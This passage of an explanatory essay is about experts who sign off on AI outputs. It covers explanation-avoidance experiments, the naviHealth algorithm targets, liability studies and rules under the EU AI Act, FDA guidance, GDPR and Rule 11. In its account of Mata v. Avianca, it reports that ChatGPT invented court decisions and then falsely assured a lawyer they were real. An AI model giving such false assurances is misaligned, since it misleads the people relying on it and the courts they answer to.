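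Some participants received a fixed $0.50 bonus, while others received $1.00 if the loan was repaid, according to Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI*. Many could choose whether to see an explanation of the risk rating, which might reveal that race or gender had affected the rating. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* reports that roughly 80% of participants chose to see the risk scores when given the option, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation.

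People whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely to want the prediction but 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation. Their reluctance almost disappeared when Chan replaced the borrowers' race and gender with an arbitrary detail, so they were not avoiding the explanation only to save effort. They seem to have avoided learning something that would have made them uncomfortable following the system and collecting the bonus. Some people did feel that discomfort, since participants who saw that race and gender had raised the risk rating were 7.4 percentage points more likely to treat the borrowers equally.

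A bonus for repayment is a form of outcome accountability, and in this study it made people less willing to look at the explanation. This need not happen everywhere, because people would have a financial reason to read an explanation that might reveal an expensive mistake. The risk is greatest when the signer's employer benefits from the recommendation and somebody else is harmed by it. For example, Herbert's company may reward him for filling posts quickly, and an explanation that listed April's postcode would oblige him to investigate. However, the participants were not professional loan officers, who would have much more than a dollar to lose by ignoring discrimination.

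A second experiment suggests that people also misjudge when an explanation would be useful. Participants considered a loan that an AI had rated high risk, possibly because of a two-year gap in the borrower's employment. They stated how much they would pay to learn whether the gap was the reason. They then learned, for free, that the borrower had spent the gap studying for a professional certificate. This made the explanation more valuable, because they now had reason to distrust the rating if it depended on the gap. Yet the amount they would pay fell by 25.6%, though it rose by 23.7% when Chan explained this reasoning to them.

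The pharmacist could easily make the same mistake. Once she learns about the man's hip operation, she may feel that she understands his case and no longer needs the system's reasons. But they would help her most at this point, because the operation may undermine the recommendation if it depends on his falling haemoglobin, and may be irrelevant otherwise.

### Judged by closeness to the algorithm

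An employer can also penalise disagreement directly. NaviHealth, owned by the American insurer UnitedHealth Group, used an algorithm called nH Predict to estimate how long older patients would need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. The patients had Medicare Advantage plans, private versions of the public health insurance for older Americans. Ross and Herman reported in *STAT* in November 2023 that managers had set employees a target of keeping patients' stays within 3% of the estimate, and later narrowed it to 1%. Employees who missed the target risked discipline or dismissal.

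One percent of an estimated 20-day stay is less than five hours. If the target applied to each patient, employees could hardly depart from the estimate. If it applied to the average across their patients, an employee who kept one patient in care longer would have to send another home early. Either way, they could not correct an algorithm whose estimates were generally too short.

Families of patients sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota (*Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*). They allege that the company used the algorithm in place of doctors' judgement and that more than 90% of appealed denials were reversed. UnitedHealth says the tool is a guide and does not make coverage decisions. In February 2025 a judge dismissed several claims but let the breach of contract claims proceed, without deciding whether the allegations were true.

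The reversal rate would not prove that 90% of all denials were wrong, because patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal. The reported target is damaging whatever the algorithm's error rate. An approval is useful only if the reviewer rejects wrong outputs more often than right ones, and a reviewer whose job depends on matching the estimate can't safely reject either. A better explanation would not have helped these employees, because they would still have been afraid to change the estimates it showed to be wrong.

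### Explaining a decision nobody can overturn

Some experts have no power to reject the AI's decision but still have to explain it to clients. Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić (2025), in *‘Let Me Explain’*, studied loan consultants at a large German bank, seed sorters at a biotechnology company and recruiters at a consumer goods company. All three groups had once made decisions that an AI system now made for them. Each system also produced some kind of explanation, which the experts often couldn't understand. Mayer and colleagues identified four ways in which the experts explained the decisions:

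| Practice | What the expert does |
|---|---|
| Masking | Hides the AI's output and gives reasons from their own expertise |
| Showcasing | Puts the AI's scores and graphs at the centre of the explanation |
| Enhancing | Combines the AI's output with their own expertise |
| Calibrating | Adjusts or refines the AI's output by technical means |

At the bank, consultants entered a customer's details and clicked a button. If the system rejected the application, it gave them a page of reasons. One consultant complained that it had cited an "unstable financial situation" to reject someone with an above-average income and no debts. Consultants worried that customers would see them as unnecessary, so they kept the screen turned away and gave their own reasons. One found it convenient to blame new thresholds caused by inflation, since the customer couldn't know better. Another told a customer that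 he must have a bad entry in his credit history, although the customer knew of no debts.

These consultants gave customers plausible reasons that had nothing to do with the actual decision, which is what critics accuse language models of doing. They did it because they were expected to have an answer. The bank had made them answerable to customers without giving them reasons they could use. Customers rarely objected. Most saw a consultant only once or a few times in several years and assumed the consultant knew best, and some tried another bank.

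The seed sorters began in the same way. They had judged seeds by sight and touch until machines took over the sorting, using X-rays and other images. When supply chain managers asked why a batch was poor, the sorters would mention colour or size, even if the model had used something else. But the managers needed to know which country each batch would suit, and they couldn't work that out from an answer like "colour", so they kept asking. The sorters started studying the images, comparing them with how the seeds later grew, and meeting the managers every week. Eventually the sorters could point to a pattern in an image and say it might mean late germination.

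Lerner and Tetlock's conditions fit this contrast well. The managers understood the subject, had a legitimate reason to ask and came back with further questions. None of this was true of the bank's customers. Unlike the consultants, the sorters could also watch the machines every day and find out how the seeds turned out. The study covered three companies, so other differences may explain the result, but it suggests that an expert can learn to give better explanations of an AI's output only with time to study it and an audience that can tell a good explanation from a bad one.

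Senior managers had often dismissed the recruiters' choice of candidates, so the recruiters welcomed the AI's personality scores as facts and showed them openly. One recruiter admitted having no idea why the system had picked out particular traits. Showing the output was more honest than hiding it, but this recruiter understood it no better than the loan consultants understood theirs.

### Who gets the blame?

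The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a system they barely controlled fails. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares this person to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver, except that the person protects the technology and its makers. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to take over in confusing conditions. Public discussion focused on their mistakes. The idea overlaps with that of a liability sink but concerns blame in general, including blame that never reaches a court.

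Explanations could make this worse by giving the impression that someone was in control. In *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022) argue that explanations can misdirect blame in two ways. An algorithm that gives reasons may look like an agent that deserves blame, which hides its developers' responsibility. The people it makes decisions about may also seem to have had control that they lacked. If a bank tells a rejected applicant that his irregular spending counted against him, others may conclude that he could have fixed the problem, although he had no way of knowing beforehand what data the system would use.

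Lima and colleagues are mainly concerned with systems that make decisions on their own, but their argument also applies to experts who sign off on a system's decisions. If the pharmacist had an explanation on her screen, an investigator may assume that she could have caught the error, even though experiments suggest the explanation may have made it harder to catch.

Studies of how observers assign blame partly support this worry. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad and colleagues asked people about hypothetical crashes in which a person and an automated system shared control of a car. When only one had made an error, people mostly blamed that one. When both had, they blamed the machine less. Elish would predict this result, and the case where both err resembles that of a signer who misses an AI's mistake.

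However, Lima and colleagues cite research in which people blamed AI systems for bail decisions about as much as they blamed human judges. An employer's description of the system can also shift blame. *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of more than 1,200 managers who reviewed work containing errors. According to HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, each manager had 20 minutes to check five documents, which the researchers attributed to an AI tool, an AI employee called ALEX-3 or a human employee called Alex. Calling the AI an employee reduced the number of errors managers found by 18%. It also lowered the accountability assigned to individuals by 9 percentage points and raised the AI's by 8.

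None of these studies tested whether giving someone an explanation makes observers blame them more. The closest test is a separate part of Chan's loan experiment, in which participants could pay a small amount to reduce the bonus of someone who had made a selfish decision. *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (Chan, 2025), the study's registered plan, distinguishes people who knew that the AI had used race, people who didn't know, and people who declined a chance to find out. According to Altiorem, penalties were 51% higher for those who chose not to find out.

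So offering an explanation can increase the blame a signer receives even if she never opens it. That seems fair if she could have read it in a minute and would have learned something important, but it is unfair if she had no time to read it or if it wouldn't have helped her recognise the error. A supplier that adds an "explain" button may shift some blame to the signer without helping her check the output.

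### Making people decide first

Designers can try to make people think before they see the AI's advice, for example by requiring them to record their own answer first. Psychologists call such measures cognitive forcing. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions with people who were choosing ingredients to make meals healthier. Some had to decide before the advice appeared, some had to ask for it, and some had to wait for it. As a group, these designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the advice and an explanation. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most, and the benefits were greater for people who enjoy demanding mental work.

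Recording an answer first doesn't guarantee that people will stand by it. The medical students in Khanna and colleagues' experiment all recorded an answer first, yet those who had favoured the right drug gave most of their points to other drugs once the AI disagreed. In the hotel review experiment, by contrast, people mostly kept their first answers despite better advice.

Cognitive forcing also can't give people knowledge they lack. A signer with no clear view of a case will record a guess before seeing the AI's advice, and comparing the two won't tell her much. A busy signer may start recording hasty answers just to reach the advice. A signer who does the job properly has to work through the whole case herself, which uses up most of the time the system was meant to save.

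Recording an expert's own answer before she sees the system's can help even if it doesn't change her decision. If the hospital had done this with the radiologist who deferred to the system, it could have seen that he disagreed and asked another radiologist to look. A hospital could record first answers for a random tenth of cases, which would take much less time than recording them all and still show how often its staff abandon correct judgements.

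### Time, authority and no penalty for refusing

A signer needs enough time to investigate a doubt, and AI can reduce that time by increasing the amount of work to approve. A July 2026 study by He and colleagues followed 802 software developers as their output doubled. If the people who approve the code work the same hours, they have half as long for each change. Suppose, with invented figures, that the pharmacist has 160 orders to review in an eight-hour shift, or three minutes for each. If the number of orders doubles, she has 90 seconds for each. A call to the ward might take five minutes, so every call uses the time for more than three other orders.

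She can still make the call if she has good reason to think this order is riskier than the rest. But on most orders she will have to accept the output or the explanation as it stands. Tech Policy Press' *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* argues that scarce time and productivity targets lead people to accept outputs routinely instead of scrutinizing them, and that users may defer to a system if its explanation takes too much effort to verify. Training people to resist automation bias won't solve this, because accepting the output may be the only way to finish the shift's work on time.

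The signer also needs the authority to refuse. The seed sorters learned to explain the machines' decisions very well, but they couldn't reverse them because the machines sorted the seeds immediately. They could vouch for what an image showed, but they couldn't meaningfully approve the sorting. For the pharmacist, authority means that when she refuses an order to stop apixaban, the drug continues while a doctor reconsiders the case, or the doctor decides at once if waiting would be dangerous. She can only delay the order if it takes effect after an hour anyway.

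Finally, rejecting must not be harder or riskier for her than approving. Even without a penalty as severe as the reported threat of dismissal at naviHealth, a hospital can unintentionally discourage rejections by letting her approve with one click but requiring a paragraph for each rejection. It could instead ask for a sentence about the evidence in both cases. Each week, it could also pick some approvals and some rejections at random for her to discuss with an experienced colleague who doesn't reveal an opinion first. She would then know before every decision that somebody competent might ask about it, and she couldn't prepare by guessing which answer the colleague wanted.

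## What do laws and professional rules require the signer to know?

Few laws or professional rules require a signer to know why an AI system reached its conclusion. Depending on the rule, she must be able to interpret and override the output, be able to review its basis, help give reasons to the person affected, or check the content herself. If she can't trace how the system reached a conclusion, she can still override it but can't explain it. Many of these duties also fall on the company that sells the system or the organisation that uses it.

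### Being able to interpret and override the output

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has its strictest rules for "high-risk" systems, which include many medical devices and software that ranks job applicants. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Under the official text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the overseer must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system.

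These are all abilities, and Article 14 mostly lets the overseer decide whether to use them. A hospital could comply even if the pharmacist approved every order without reading it. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a list of wanted people. At least two competent people must separately verify each match before anyone acts on it. This requirement does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where the law considers it disproportionate.

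A user can interpret an output correctly without knowing the reasons for it. Under Article 13, a high-risk system must be transparent enough for the organisations that use it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the instructions must state how accurate the system is and what known circumstances could affect that accuracy, but they must describe its ability to explain its output only "where applicable". A screen that showed "Stop apixaban. Confidence: 87%" might therefore comply if the instructions explained what the 87% meant and when it was unreliable.

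So the pharmacist could probably sign an untraceable conclusion under these rules. The instructions would also give her some of what she needs to claim the system is reliable on cases like this one. If they warned that accuracy falls after surgery, she would know to ask whether the patient had had an operation.

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The article doesn't mention time, but a pharmacist with 90 seconds for each order could reasonably argue that she lacks the necessary support.

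None of these three articles applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved their start to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Herbert's company therefore has until the first date, and the pharmacist's hospital, if it is in the EU, has until the second. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), these dates are fixed regardless of when technical standards are ready.

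A system already in use on the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The Omnibus also weakened a duty that already applies. Employers previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding.

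Herbert's employer won't necessarily avoid the high-risk rules by having him approve each rejection. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) reports that the Commission's draft guidance considers how much the system actually influences the decision, even when a human formally makes it.

### Being able to review the basis

American law comes closer to requiring a traceable conclusion, but only as a condition for avoiding regulation. In 2016 Congress excluded some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* lists the criteria, one of which is that the software must be intended to let a healthcare professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them when deciding about a patient.

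This criterion concerns the manufacturer's intent, so a clinician who skips the review doesn't break it. Software that fails the criterion is a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can still authorise on evidence that it is safe and effective. Software that analyses medical images can't use the exemption, so the deferential radiologist's system would have been a device no matter how good its explanations were. An American clinician may therefore follow an untraceable recommendation from an authorised device, but a manufacturer that sells untraceable treatment advice without authorisation is taking a legal risk.

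It is less clear what counts as the basis of a recommendation. The FDA's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (29 January 2026), replaced a version issued three weeks earlier. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, it recommends stating in plain language the software's intended use, intended patients and required inputs, and how its makers developed and validated the algorithm. Most of this describes the system rather than the patient, so the pharmacist could read all of it without learning why the system recommends stopping this man's apixaban. The 2022 version also recommended that the output point out missing, corrupted or unexpected data, which might have alerted her to a blood sample from the wrong patient.

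The FDA's commissioner presented the January revision as a way to promote AI, but the guidance doesn't mention AI specifically (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026, *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*). A manufacturer must therefore decide for itself whether a language model's rationale counts as the basis for a recommendation, even though the rationale may not reflect how the model reached that recommendation.

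Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that software for time-critical decisions may fail the FDA's independent-review criterion, though the agency hasn't defined "time-critical". Stopping an anticoagulant overnight, when the patient may be bleeding, could well qualify. The FDA also considers how automated the software is, according to the National Law Review.

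However, Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* reports that the new version more explicitly permits software to give a single recommendation. The pharmacist might then see "stop apixaban" without a lower dose listed beside it, and she would have to think of the alternative herself.

### Giving reasons to the person affected

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions cover contracts, decisions authorised by law and explicit consent. An organisation can try to avoid the article by adding a human signer, but under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, a token review is not enough. The reviewer must have the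 authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

The Court of Justice of the EU made this route harder in its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023 (case C-634/21). A German lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a credit agency. SCHUFA gave her only general information about its method and argued that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, the law would leave a gap in her protection, because SCHUFA would not have to explain the score and the lender usually couldn't.

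A signature therefore doesn't guarantee that the law will treat the signer as the decision-maker. If Herbert almost always followed his system's ranking, April could argue that the ranking was the real decision. The ruling concerned a credit agency that sent its score to another company, so how far it applies to an employer's own software is uncertain.

People subject to an automated decision can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Court of Justice of the EU, 2025), a mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment rated her creditworthiness as insufficient. The company that assessed her said it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". An Austrian court found this explanation inadequate. A later court appointed an expert, who thought the woman needed the mathematical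 formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and a year's worth of other scores calculated by the same rule, so that she could check the company's answer.

The Court of Justice, by contrast, held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The central requirement, as quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*, is to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied". The Court added that it might be enough to tell someone to what extent different personal data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the information to a data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides.

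The words "actually applied" mean that the explanation must be faithful. A plausible justification that a language model wrote afterwards wouldn't be enough, nor would the reasons the German loan consultants made up for their customers. An organisation that can't trace how its system reached a conclusion can't meet this duty, whoever signed. But the duty applies only to decisions that count as automated under Article 22. If Herbert really weighs the applications himself, April has no right under this provision to learn how the ranking worked.

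Article 86 of the AI Act partly fills that gap. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on output from most Annex III systems, whether or not a person was involved. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, someone significantly and adversely affected can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. April could use this right, but the man on apixaban probably couldn't, because medical devices come under Annex I.

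It is unclear how much April would learn. The company might reply that software ranked the applicants and that Herbert rejected her because others had more experience. That describes the AI's role and the main element of the decision, and it could be true even if the system mentioned limited experience only when an applicant was Black. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation, argues that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge the decision. That reading would require more than this reply, but the text of Article 86 doesn't settle whether it is correct. An opinion piece published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, predicts that the right will have limited practical effect alongside the GDPR's own right to explanation.

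Even the date when the Article 86 right to an explanation starts to apply is debatable. The Omnibus postponed only the first three sections of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the right appears to have applied since 2 August 2026. However, those sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk. A company could argue that no system counts as high-risk until December 2027, and therefore that it doesn't have to provide explanations before then.

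American lenders have had a similar duty for decades. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific principal reasons or say that the applicant can ask for them. Stating that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. Under the official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered, and the lender can't leave out a principal one. The commentary also suggests that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

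In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau applied this duty to AI. A lender can't claim as an excuse that its algorithm is too complex to explain, and if it uses a second model to approximate that algorithm, it must be able to validate the approximation. The duty comes from the statute and the regulation, so it doesn't depend on the circular. It would rule out refusing a loan on an untraceable conclusion, and might rule out some feature attributions, such as the simplified LIME explanation that attributed half of the result to each of two conditions when the system required both.

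Yet an accurate feature attribution could satisfy the lender's duty without helping the loan officer judge whether the applicant would have repaid. The commentary lets a lender write "length of residence" without explaining how or why it counted against the applicant. The applicant can then ask about that factor or correct it, but the loan officer who approved the refusal learns only that it mattered.

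### Having checked the content

Lawyers face a stricter rule, because a court treats their signature as a statement about the content. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who presents a document to a court certifies that its legal arguments have a proper basis, to the best of their knowledge after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances".

The best-known failure is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), an injury suit against an airline. Steven Schwartz, one of the plaintiff's lawyers, used ChatGPT for research, and it invented court decisions. When he asked whether one of them was real, ChatGPT replied that it was, and that the others were in reputable legal databases. Another lawyer, Peter LoDuca, signed the court filing that cited them without reading any of the cases, because he trusted Schwartz, a longtime colleague. The judge fined the two lawyers and their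 firm $5,000, but wrote that there is nothing inherently improper about using a reliable AI tool for assistance.

Schwartz did check, but only by asking the chatbot that had produced the error. LoDuca's mistake was to rely on Schwartz, a colleague he had good reason to trust, as the physicists in Hardwig's example relied on theirs. In an ordinary firm, someone in that chain of trust would have read the cases, but LoDuca didn't know that Schwartz had relied on a chatbot.

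In *Ayinde* (2025), the High Court in England ruled that lawyers who use AI for research must check it against authoritative sources before they use it in their work. The duty also covers lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research, just as they would be responsible for relying on a trainee's work. A barrister in *Ayinde* had cited five cases that didn't exist. In another case heard with it, 18 of the 45 cases cited didn't exist, and the solicitor had relied on his own client's research. The court referred the lawyers to their regulators and warned that the worst cases could lead to contempt proceedings or a police investigation.

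Neither court expected the lawyers to know how ChatGPT had found its citations. A lawyer can confirm that a case exists by looking it up in an official database, without any explanation from the AI. She must also read it, because a real case may not support her argument. Neither court would accept the system's usual accuracy as a reason to sign a filing with a citation she could not trace.

For other legal work, a tool's track record can reduce how much the lawyer needs to check. In Formal Opinion 512 (2024), the American Bar Association advised that the amount of checking depends on the tool and the task. If a lawyer has tested a tool on a smaller set of contracts by reading them herself, she may not need to read every contract in a larger set that it summarises. The opinion accepts something close to "the system is reliable on cases like this", provided the lawyer did the testing. The pharmacist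 would not meet that condition with a system her hospital had bought and tested.

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required organisations to label AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and somebody holds editorial responsibility for it. Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026) reports that the Commission's guidelines, published in November, make fact-checking "a minimum requirement" and reject "cursory editorial approval". An editor who has an untraceable text and no time to check it can still publish it with a label.

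Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* confirms that the exemption also ends if an AI system makes substantive changes after the editor signs off. A hospital could easily overlook this safeguard. If the system updated its recommendation after the pharmacist approved it, her signature would be on a version she had never read.

Software developers have written a similar rule for themselves. Thousands of programmers contribute to Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers, and each adds a "Signed-off-by" line to their code. The line mainly certifies that they have the legal right to contribute the code, but it doesn't certify that the code works. The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* document forbids AI agents to add the line, because only a human can legally make that certification. It also gives the human submitter duties well beyond the certificate, including reviewing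 all AI-generated code and taking full responsibility for the contribution.

It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) traces the rule to a 2025 meeting where the project's maintainers agreed that human accountability was non-negotiable. An earlier version of the Linux kernel document also asked contributors to disclose AI help with an "Assisted-by" tag.

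A developer who signed off code she couldn't follow would break this rule, but she doesn't need to know how the model came to write it. The document also requires the AI assistant to give her something she can check. If the assistant reports a bug that isn't trivial, it must try to write a reproducer, a test that makes the bug appear, and must state what it could not build or test. The maintainers required this because they were losing too much time to unverified reports. Like the highlighted path through a maze, a reproducer can be checked directly, because the developer can run it and see whether the bug occurs. None of the other rules discussed here requires such evidence.

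### Liability for following or rejecting the advice

A signer who complies with these rules can still owe damages to an injured patient. Liability usually depends on whether she met the standard of care, meaning what a reasonably competent professional would have done. In *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019) examined how American law would probably apply to doctors who use AI. A doctor who provides standard care is generally not liable, even if the AI correctly recommended something else and the patient is harmed, but one who departs from standard care on the AI's advice risks liability if the advice is wrong. They concluded that the law encourages doctors to use AI mainly to confirm what they would have done anyway.

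If so, a signer has little legal reason to follow the AI in the cases where it might improve on her own judgement. Courts have hardly tested this. Mello and Guha (2024), in *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care AI Tools*, searched American court decisions for physical injuries involving software errors and found only 51 cases, few of them about modern AI. Researchers have therefore asked members of the public to act as jurors in invented cases.

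In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor in a story where a patient was harmed after the doctor received AI advice about a drug dose. The AI recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor more favourably for accepting it than for rejecting it. When it recommended unusual care, rejecting it gave the doctor no similar advantage. These participants were therefore less hostile to following unusual AI advice than Price and colleagues' analysis suggests.

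In a later experiment, *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein and colleagues (2025) described to participants a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. The table shows how many participants sided with the patient who was suing.

| What the AI did | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| There was no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
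| It missed the abnormality too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| It found the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |

Overruling a correct AI made the radiologist look worse, by 16.6 percentage points for the bleed and 13.5 for the cancer. Agreeing with a wrong AI gave little or no protection compared with having no AI. A radiologist who knew these results would have a reason to order another test whenever the AI flagged something, even if she was confident it was a false alarm. The radiologist who deferred to his system could not expect much sympathy either, since it also missed the tumour and he had suspected it himself.

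Some participants also learned how often the AI raised false alarms. In the brain-bleed case, this made them clearly less likely to side with the patient when the radiologist had overruled the AI. Overruling an alarm looks much less careless to people who know that, say, half of the alarms are false than to people who assume they are nearly always right. This is a strong practical reason to record a system's error rates where the signer and, later, a court can find them.

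Mock jurors are only a rough guide to real trials. These participants read short descriptions online and decided alone, while real jurors hear expert witnesses and deliberate together. In England, a judge decides medical negligence claims without a jury. Neither experiment varied whether the doctor had an explanation for the AI's advice, so it is unknown whether an explanation would make jurors harsher or more lenient.

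The law may also move some of the cost away from signers. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, explicitly covers software. It lets a court presume that a product was defective if technical complexity makes the defect excessively difficult for the claimant to prove and a defect is at least likely. The difficulty of proving a defect is the main reason English claimants find it easier to sue the clinician than the manufacturer, but the directive doesn't apply in England. In the EU, a patient could still sue the expert who approved the recommendation, and the manufacturer could try to blame the expert for not catching the error.

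## What should an explanation contain for an expert who has to sign?

An expert who has to sign needs to see the facts that support an AI's recommendation, a quick way to check each one, the evidence against the recommendation, and a statement of what information the system can't access. Regulators and researchers have proposed different parts of this list. Experiments suggest that people catch more errors when they can see sources, but most participants were members of the public rather than experts.

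### Official proposals

*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021) sets out the position of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). An explainable system should give evidence or reasons for its output, in a form its intended users can understand. The explanation should correctly reflect how the system produced the output. The system should operate only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when its confidence in the output is high enough.

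NIST calls the last principle "knowledge limits". If someone gives a bird-identification program a picture of an apple, it should report that it can't find a bird. If the picture shows a bird but is too blurry for the program to identify the bird, it should report that instead. A hospital system designed only for patients who haven't had surgery should give no recommendation for a man who has had a hip operation.

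A system can be confident and work within its design but still be wrong, for example because it read an old blood test. Phillips and colleagues also separate the accuracy of an explanation from the accuracy of the decision. An explanation could therefore satisfy all four of their principles even if the expert can't check it.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, sorts explanations into six types by what they are about. The table lists the types from the ICO's *What goes into an explanation?*, with invented examples.

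| Type | What it covers | Example for the pharmacist |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale | The reasons for the decision, in plain language | "His haemoglobin has fallen and his kidney function is poor." |
| Responsibility | Who runs the system, and whom to ask for a human review | The telephone number of the team in charge |
| Data | Which data went into this decision, and where they came from | "Kidney function: hospital laboratory, Tuesday 07:10" |
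| Fairness | How the organisation prevents bias, and whether it treated this person equitably | "Error rates are similar for men and women." |
| Safety and performance | How the organisation makes the system accurate, reliable and secure | "Wrong in 5% of test cases" |
| Impact | How the organisation considers and monitors the system's effects on people | "We review every stroke that follows a stopped anticoagulant." |

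The ICO wrote this guidance mainly for organisations that must explain decisions to the people affected, though it also mentions staff who use AI systems. The data explanation is probably the most useful for a signer. The ICO points out that someone who knows which data went into a decision can challenge it if those data were wrong or irrelevant, or if relevant data were missing. The pharmacist could use the same information to challenge a recommendation before anyone acts on it.

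Organisations don't have to follow this advice, which ICO and The Alan Turing Institute's *Explaining AI in practice* describes as good practice, not a statutory code. The advice may also change, because the regulator put it under review after a data law passed in June 2025, according to ICO and The Alan Turing Institute's *Explaining decisions made with AI*.

Another approach is to ask the people who will use the explanations. In *What Clinicians Want*, Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019) surveyed clinicians in intensive care and emergency departments about which explanations matter most to them and when these increase their trust. Clinicians know best what they have time to read and which terms they understand. But the survey was about trust, and an explanation may increase a doctor's trust even when the system is wrong.

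*Informing clinical assessment by contextualizing post-hoc explanations of risk prediction models* (2023) explores explanations for type 2 diabetes that draw on authoritative medical sources the prediction model didn't use. A link to the hospital's guideline on apixaban would help the pharmacist in a similar way. Because the guideline is independent of the system, she can judge the recommendation against it. She can use it to look up what to do if a patient's kidney function is poor, but she has to check separately whether that applies to this patient.

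### Evidence for and against each option

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, argues that the recommendation is part of the problem. He imagines two friends, both with good judgement. Bluster always tells you what to do and then defends it. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you the evidence for and against it. When Miller asked an audience of more than 100 people which friend they would prefer, only three chose Bluster. Their preference doesn't show which friend would help them decide better.

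Miller calls the approach modelled on Prudence "evaluative AI". The system may narrow down the options, but it doesn't have to recommend one. The person chooses which options to examine, and the system presents evidence for and against each. In Miller's example, a doctor is diagnosing a skin lesion that could be any of seven conditions, and the system highlights three. If the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, she sees that the lesion's colour, scarring, occasional bleeding and position on the back support this diagnosis, while its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it.

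Conventional explanations usually defend a single answer. They may give a doctor the system's reasons for not choosing melanoma, but they leave out the evidence that the lesion is a melanoma. Miller also cites a study of trainee anaesthetists. Those who fixed on their first idea did badly, and those who kept an open mind about every option did not do much better. The best trainees formed an early view and then looked for evidence against it.

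The pharmacist could compare the evidence for and against stopping apixaban, lowering the dose and keeping the current dose. She would make the decision herself and could give her own reasons for it. The system could still mislead her by leaving out the right option or missing a fact that affects all three.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested a version of this idea based on a measure called the weight of evidence. For a hypothesis *h* and a piece of evidence *x*, the weight is

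log [P(*x* | *h*) / P(*x* | not *h*)]

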